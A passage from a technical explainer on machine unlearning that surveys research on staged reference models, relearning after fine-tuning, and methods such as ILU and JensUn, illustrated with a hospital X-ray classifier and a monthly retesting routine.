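Using retained data isn't enough to reach the reference either. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) derives the remaining error of several popular methods in linear regression. One of them, GradDiff, lowers the loss on the retained data while raising it on the forget set. In the one-weight model before fine-tuning, with 90 retained points at 0 and 10 forget points at 1, giving the two losses equal importance leads to a weight of −0.125, whereas the reference is 0. GradDiff overshoots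 because it pushes the weight away from the forget points, which retraining ignores.

According to Zhao and colleagues, a Newton step leaves no such error in linear regression. That result assumes a single training stage, so it doesn't extend to the staged reference. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) adds that when a loss has several local minima, methods that combine ascent with ordinary training can converge to a different minimum from the one that retraining reaches.

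### When the weights hold too little information

The remaining way to avoid the trade-off is to give up path-independence by recording the training history. Knowing the order of the stages may still not be enough for a local method. Yu and colleagues show that the same data can produce different models. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which different datasets produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion.

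Suppose a model stores only the median of its training data. One dataset is −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and another is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Both have a median of 0. Removing three zeros changes the first median to −1 and the second to 1. An unlearning method that receives only the stored median and the three zeros has the same input in both cases, so it can't give both correct answers. The missing information is about the retained data, since this example has no order of stages to recover.

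The same difficulty arises in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Suppose the model learns one number for each category of example, and every label is +1 or −1. A category with one label of each kind gets the value 0, and so does a category with three of each. Removing one positive label should change the first category's value much more than the second's. We can't tell the categories apart from their trained values, but we can from the number of examples in each, which determines the curvature of the loss in this model.

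The paper calculates how much information about its data the stored model must contain to support such deletions. For one family of datasets with 8,000 examples, the ordinary ridge-regression weights are always zero, so they contain no information about the dataset. Exact unlearning of single examples would require at least 1,585 bits. The result doesn't rule out forget-only unlearning for every model. A large network that has memorised much of its training data might contain enough information, but no one has shown how to extract it reliably.

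Besides dates and datasets, a useful training history for the hospital should therefore include curvature estimates or checkpoints from each stage, or the retained scans themselves.

### Choosing a reference for a model with a history

A developer who knows the training history can aim for the staged reference. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) does this for requests to unlearn whole training stages. Its training method resembles the one in the theorem, with a penalty in each stage for moving away from the previous weights.

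To approximate this reference, they store two records for each stage: the change it made to the weights and an estimate of the curvature of its loss. When someone asks for the removal of a stage, the method starts with the reverse of that stage's change. It then multiplies this correction by

(H + λI)⁻¹λ

for every later stage that stays, where H is that stage's curvature and λ is the strength of the penalty. Like the similar factor in Source, it shrinks the correction in directions where a later stage's loss curves steeply and leaves it almost unchanged in flat ones. The method adds the result to the current weights, and needs neither the forget set nor the retain set at that point.

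Hu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, divided into 30 tasks that the model learned one after another. They trained only the last three layers, on top of a fixed pretrained ResNet-18.

| Method | Distance from the staged reference | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0835 | 261 | 974 |
| Correction with simplified curvature | 0.0094 | 284 | 1,130 |
| Correction with more detailed curvature | 0.0087 | 269 | 5,679 |
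| Retraining | 0 | 951 | 932 |

Using the stored records removed about nine tenths of the distance in less than a third of the time retraining took. This is good evidence that a developer who has kept the right records can aim at a staged reference. It is less clear how well the method would work for the hospital, which fine-tunes a whole network and wants to remove forty scans rather than an entire task. Hu and colleagues expect their method to extend to deleting individual examples.

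The order of deletions also matters. Hu and colleagues removed the same tasks in two sequences. In the first, each request covered only tasks that the model had learned since the previous deletion. In the second, some requests covered older tasks, whose influence earlier corrections had already mixed with other changes. With the more detailed curvature, the final error was about twice as large in the second sequence.

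After several deletions, a model can be compared with more than one reference, even when its complete history is known. Suppose the hospital has unlearned one patient's scans, and then a second patient asks for removal. The hospital could compare its model with one that never trained on either patient's scans. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) instead proposes a reference that never trained on the second patient's scans, but did train on the first patient's and then unlearned them in the same way as the hospital's model.

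This comparison isolates the effect of the data that the second patient asked the hospital to remove. But if the first removal left traces, the reference may contain the same traces, and a perfect match would not reveal them. A hospital that uses this reference therefore needs separate evidence that the first removal worked.

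## Whether unlearned data stays removed after later fine-tuning

Suppose the patient asks for deletion before the hospital buys its new X-ray machine. The hospital unlearns the patient's forty scans, and the model matches the retrained reference on every check. A month later, the hospital fine-tunes the model on 2,000 scans from the new machine. Although none of these scans are from this patient, the fine-tuning can cause relearning, in which the model regains what the hospital removed.

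Unlearned data can resurface after fine-tuning because a model that has unlearned it and a model that never trained on it may give the same answers for different reasons. For example, a classifier might recall an image's label when m × s is above 0.6, where m is the strength of its memory of that image and s is a weight shared by all images. Suppose s is 1, and m is 1 for a patient's scans and 2 for the retained images. An unlearning method could halve s, which lowers the score to 0.5 for the patient's scans and to 1 for retained images, still above the threshold. Further training on retained images then pushes s back to 1, because higher scores lower their loss, and the score for the patient's scans returns to 1 as well. In a model that never trained on those scans, m is low, say 0.5, so their score is only 0.5 even when s is 1.

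### Why the reference needs the same fine-tuning

A change in forget accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show relearning. In the invented figures used earlier, fine-tuning lowers the reference's score from 36 of the patient's 40 scans to 32, so an unlearned model that stays at 36 ends four scans too high. With different fine-tuning data, both models might gain four scans because they became better at reading fractures, which wouldn't be a sign of relearning.

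The hospital therefore has to fine-tune the reference in the same way and compare the two changes:

relearning = (U₁ − U₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

U is the unlearned model's forget accuracy and C is the reference model's, with 0 marking values before fine-tuning and 1 marking values after it. In the first case, the result is (36 − 36) − (32 − 36) = 4 scans.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) used this kind of control for a language model. Although the later fine-tuning included some of the forgotten examples, the control remained poor at reproducing the forgotten answers. Most studies of language models lack such a control because retraining takes too much compute.

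### Image classifiers and image generators

The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. *From Dormant to Deleted* tests unlearning on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The forget set is 500 unusual aeroplane images, which a network tends to mislabel unless it has trained on them. Several unlearning methods lowered forget accuracy to around 50%, close to that of a reference model retrained without the images. After ten epochs of fine-tuning on the retain set alone, with a very small step size, forget accuracy rose to nearly 100% for three of the methods, while the reference stayed just below 50%. Neither the unlearned models nor the reference saw a forgotten image during fine-tuning, so the difference must come from what the unlearned models had kept.

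The effect was visible only because the images were unusual. The reference model already labelled almost all typical or randomly chosen aeroplanes correctly, so there was little room for relearning to show. The hospital would have the same problem if it tested only easy scans, because the informative scans are those that the reference model gets wrong.

The methods that allowed the most relearning had also moved the weights least from the original model. This fits the example with m and s, in which a small change to a shared weight hides the memory without removing it. Recovery was somewhat weaker with unseen test images in place of the retain set. Developers often mix old training data into fine-tuning to preserve the model's earlier skills, and this old data may be more likely than new data to bring back what was unlearned.

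Reload has an advantage here because its last stage is itself fine-tuning on the retain set. Its small gap from the reference on CIFAR-100 was therefore measured after the kind of training that undid the unlearning of aeroplanes. The reference scored 75%, which left plenty of room for any recovery to show. However, Newatia and colleagues didn't then fine-tune the unlearned model on new data.

Image generators have a similar weakness. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) removed concepts from two versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and found that fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated images could bring the concepts back. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) found that work on erasing concepts still paid limited attention to whether the erasure survives fine-tuning.

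### Which fine-tuning data brings text back

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that tests whether language models relearn more from text that is closer to the forgotten subject. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant text described the character, the next covered wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was *lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler text. None of the texts contained the answers to the test questions. The other two tests covered hazardous biology and famous people.

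The score is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the original model's answer, divided by the length of the original model's answer.

| Forgotten subject | Method | After unlearning | After high-relevance text | After middle | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 29% | 49% | 35% | 29% |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 28% | 49% | 33% | 29% |
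| Hazardous biology | Gradient ascent | 12% | 31% | 17% | 15% |
| Hazardous biology | NPO | 8% | 26% | 17% | 15% |
| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 18% | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Famous people | NPO | 11% | 25% | 26% | 10% |

Most of the table supports Hu and colleagues' conclusion that relevance matters. Their conclusion that every kind of text raised the score is wrong for famous people, where filler lowered the score for both of these methods and for a third, SCRUB. Without a retrained control, it is also unclear how much of the rise was relearning. A model never trained on Harry Potter might also use more of the original wording after fine-tuning on a description of the character.

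*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the three texts differed in length, so one pass through a longer text gave the model more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the tests with equal numbers of steps and recorded the highest score at any step, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter, the filler did about as well as the other two texts.

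They suspected that sentence structure mattered more than topic. To test this, they took a Llama-2 model that had learned 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of them. They then checked whether the model could again answer questions of the form "What is the full name of the author born in…?" after fine-tuning on one of two sets. One set contained other questions about the unlearned authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions of the same form, also asking for full names, but about authors the model was meant to keep.

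Fine-tuning on similarly worded questions about other people brought back more names than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors, with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about other people restored the missing names within a few steps, while the questions about the same authors restored nothing, even though they contained the authors' names.

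The researchers measured the similarity between two sentences by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. The similarly worded set scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the set about the same authors scored 0.23.

An analysis of the answers suggests why wording mattered. Every answer began with a stock phrase like "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Unlearning raised the loss on the phrase far more than on the name. Fine-tuning on similar questions restored the phrase, and the name came back with it. The phrase corresponds to s in the earlier example, and the name is the memory that unlearning left in place.

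This is strong evidence for rigid question-and-answer data. It explains the BLUR results less well, because the similarity scores for all three levels lay between 0.18 and 0.23, too close together to explain much. It is also unclear what the equivalent would be in X-ray images. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a more general theory. Unlearning lowers the chance of the forgotten answer but leaves the underlying knowledge intact, and training on later data raises that chance again if the data produces a similar enough internal response in the model. The theory covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, not through original training.

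### Telling hidden knowledge from lost knowledge

If relearning depends on what remains inside the model, a developer might detect the risk before any fine-tuning. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared the internal signals of language models before unlearning, after it, and after further fine-tuning. They ran the same texts through each version and measured how far each layer's main direction of variation had turned and how far its average signal had moved. They also measured how sensitive the outputs were to each weight, and compared the signals using *centred kernel alignment*, which is 1 when two sets of signals have the same structure and near 0 when they have nothing in common.

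In one experiment, Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, received 100 removal requests in a row. Before unlearning, it correctly predicted 78.9% of the words in the forget set and 65.5% of those in the retain set. The table gives the results for gradient ascent.

| Step size | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after fine-tuning | Retain accuracy after unlearning | Retain accuracy after fine-tuning |
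|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

All three models appeared to have forgotten the text. With the two smaller step sizes, the internal signals had kept most of their structure, and brief fine-tuning restored the model. With the largest, the signals had changed in many layers and didn't recover. Whether the signals recovered depended little on whether the fine-tuning used the forgotten text, retained text or an unrelated collection. The test with unrelated text is the most informative, because any working model can learn the forgotten text by training on it again.

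The case where unlearning lasted isn't a good example for the hospital, because the model also lost knowledge it was meant to keep. Xu and colleagues say good unlearning should be irreversible only for the forget set, which they present as a goal for future methods.

Their measures are more useful as a warning. If the classifier's answers on the patient's scans have changed sharply but its internal signals have hardly changed, the hospital should expect relearning. Similar signals alone are weak evidence of this, because a retrained model may also process ordinary X-rays much as the original did. The hospital would have to make the comparison before deleting the original model.

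### Training the removal to withstand fine-tuning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty during unlearning. Their method, ILU (invariant LLM unlearning), minimises

unlearning loss + λ(∂L(w·θ; D)/∂w)², at w = 1.

D is a dataset for some ordinary task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and w is a dummy multiplier on the model's outputs, fixed at 1. If the derivative is zero, scaling the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss on D. This is meant to make later fine-tuning work less against the unlearning. But constraining a single multiplier leaves the model free to change in nearly all other ways, so ILU's results support it more than this argument does.

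The researchers used unlearning to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a language model, and then fine-tuned the model separately on each of six ordinary tasks. They scored it by the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that it got wrong, averaged over three points in each run.

| Method | Score before fine-tuning | Average score during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
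| No unlearning | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| RMU with ILU | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| NPO with ILU | 0.56 | 0.56 |

For these results, ILU used only school mathematics problems as D, so the other five tasks, which included sorting news articles and judging film reviews, were new to it. RMU with ILU averaged between 0.62 and 0.67 on each of the five. Using three datasets during unlearning instead of one brought no improvement. The model with RMU and ILU learned the new tasks about as well as the one with RMU alone, averaging 82.3% against 82.4%.

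The contrast was starker in a test on BBC news articles, where NPO cut a score for word-for-word recall from 58.4 to 2.5. Fine-tuning on unrelated pronoun puzzles then raised it back to 57.3. With ILU, the score stayed at 0 after every fine-tuning task.

TAR, an older approach, simulates fine-tuning during unlearning and adjusts the model to withstand it. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, TAR and ILU both averaged 0.70, but TAR took about five days and ILU about two hours. In the aeroplane experiments, TAR added no resistance to fine-tuning, so success with language models may not carry over to a hospital's classifier.

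A model could also resist relearning by becoming hard to teach anything. Such a model would be useless to a hospital that needs to adapt it to a new machine. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) tries to prevent this. Its method records a weight update, applies it to the unlearned model and a frozen reference, and trains the unlearned model so that the two still agree on retained data after the update. Short learning trials then help choose which version to release.

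### Unlearning for longer with a gentler loss

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, developed JensUn, which trains a language model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. For both aims it uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JSD(P, Q) = ½KL(P, M) + ½KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence used by JensUn can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, and its gradient is small at the start of unlearning. KL, the divergence used earlier to compare two models' outputs, has no upper bound and starts with a large gradient. If the model gives the first word of "No idea" a probability of q, the size of the gradient on its output scores is 2(1 − q) with KL and q(1 − q)·ln((1 + q)/q) with JensUn. For q = 0.001, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. The retain-set gradient is zero at the start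 because the model hasn't changed yet, so nothing balances the large KL gradient. JensUn's smaller initial gradient lets it run for longer without ruining the model.

To test it, the team wrote 100 questions about five historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars, a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland. They counted a fact as remembered if the model got it right in any of 15 rewordings, with or without other questions placed before it. Llama-3.2-3B originally remembered 76% of the facts.

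| Method | Unlearning steps | After unlearning | After unrelated fine-tuning | After retain-set fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence to a refusal | 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn | 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The unrelated data had nothing in common with the five subjects, so it tested fine-tuning on data unlike that used in unlearning. JensUn did well on this test after both 200 and 400 steps of unlearning. Fine-tuning on the retain set was a harder test. The 200-step version of JensUn rose from 0% to 23%, level with RMU, which had started 11 points higher. The 400-step version held up much better, which could not have been predicted from the first measurements of 0% for the 200-step version and 1% for the 400-step version.

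In a harder test, the team fine-tuned the model on the forgotten questions about two subjects and measured how much it remembered of the other three. It remembered 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

A model trained without these subjects would probably guess rather than say "No idea", so JensUn leaves a visible trace. It is better suited to removing a topic than to hiding that someone asked for deletion. The tests also had no retrained control, but the model remembered only three of 100 facts after ordinary fine-tuning, so there was little relearning to compare with a control.

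### Other ways to prevent relearning

*Varied wording* follows from the finding about sentence structure. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the forgotten questions in different forms before unlearning them, which reduced their similarity to the later fine-tuning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, later fine-tuning brought back no names. Unlearning also needed fewer steps and did less harm, and a combined score on the retained authors rose from 0.16 to 0.31. The later data was still name questions about other invented authors, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when the later task is different.

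One option for image classifiers is to move the weights further from their original values. One method in *From Dormant to Deleted* adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new images. The main tests used retained images for the later fine-tuning, not images with a different contrast or grain.

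*Distillation* trains a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the outputs of the unlearned one, so it can learn only what those outputs reveal. In the example with m and s, the new network would learn to produce a score of 0.5 without acquiring the old m. But if the unlearned model is still unusually confident about the patient's scans, the new network may learn some of that confidence. Copying outputs over 19,960 scans for 400 epochs would also take about as much computation as retraining, and the hospital has the correct labels for those scans, so it should retrain instead. Distillation makes more sense for a developer who wants to remove a subject but can't identify every document the model learned it from.

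*Leaving the data out before training* is the surest protection, because the model then has nothing to relearn. The aeroplane experiments support this, since only the model trained without those images stayed near 50%. The hospital could leave out scans it expects to have to delete, such as those of patients who have already objected. Leaving out scans the model has already been trained on means retraining it, which requires enough other data. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), a language model trained from random weights on only the data to be retained scored almost zero, because it never learned basic language.

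*Exclusive Unlearning* makes a model forget everything outside a chosen field, including how to answer harmful requests. After the model was fine-tuned on 400 ordinary instructions, about 40% of harmful requests succeeded, and the paper recommends the method only for models that won't be fine-tuned later.

### A retesting routine for a model that keeps changing

The hospital plans to fine-tune every month, so it needs to know after each update whether earlier removals have held. It can't test the patient's forty scans again, because it has deleted them. What it can test is the method, on scans it is still allowed to keep:

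1. Choose ten trial patients with forty scans each, including some with unusual bones or injuries.
2. Train a reference without those 400 scans, and unlearn them from a copy of the deployed model with the method used for real requests.
3. Record how many trial scans each model labels correctly, how well a membership inference attack does on them, and accuracy on unseen scans from both machines.
4. Give both models every fine-tuning that the deployed model receives, with the same settings. If the fine-tuning data include any trial scans, leave them out for these two models.
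5. Repeat the measurements on the versions that correspond to the one about to go into use.

The reference requires one full retraining at the start. After that, each update adds two fine-tuning runs of 200,000 gradient computations, or about 5% of a retraining. These figures don't include the compute needed to refresh the cache that Reload uses.

The hospital should decide in advance how large a difference it will tolerate. Suppose three references trained with different random seeds differ by up to nine trial scans, so the hospital sets the limit at ten. The table gives invented results for two unlearning methods.

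| Measurement | Reference, before → after | Method A, before → after | Method B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial scans correct, out of 400 | 360 → 320 | 362 → 324 | 362 → 352 |
| Membership attack AUC | 50% → 51% | 51% → 52% | 52% → 64% |
| Accuracy on unseen old-machine scans | 90% → 80% | 90% → 81% | 90% → 80% |
| Accuracy on unseen new-machine scans | 75% → 88% | 75% → 88% | 75% → 88% |

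Method A passes. Its count of trial scans fell by 38 and the reference's fell by 40, so the relearning measure is (324 − 362) − (320 − 360) = 2 scans. The final gap of 324 − 320 = 4 scans is also within the limit, and the attack does about as well on Method A as on the reference.

Method B fails, with (352 − 362) − (320 − 360) = 30 scans. Its forget accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88%, while its accuracy on unseen scans from the old machine fell by ten points. Accuracy on the trial scans should have fallen by about as much, so comparing the two drops would have shown a problem even without a reference. Someone who looked only at forget accuracy might have concluded that the method was forgetting more.

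After a failure, the hospital should keep using the previous version. It could try the update again without mixing in old scans, or with fewer steps, and test the result. If the trial still fails, it has to assume that the real removals are at risk too, and retrain without the deleted scans. Unlearning them again would require the scans or a valid gradient for them, and the hospital probably no longer has either.

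Each result should be compared with the measurements from the day of the trial removal, not with the previous month's. If every monthly update leaves the unlearned model another four scans above the reference, no monthly increase exceeds the limit of ten, but the total after three months is twelve.

For a language model, the tester should ask each question in several ways. When Singh and colleagues counted the worst result over many rewordings, the measured forget accuracy of unlearned models rose by up to 43%. At least one trial run should use fine-tuning data with the same question format as the forget set, because Yoon and colleagues saw names return with such data. The tester should also measure recovery at several points during that run, because it can peak before the end.

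The routine covers only the hospital's own updates. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that anyone with the weights of an unlearned language model can often recover the removed knowledge with a little fine-tuning.
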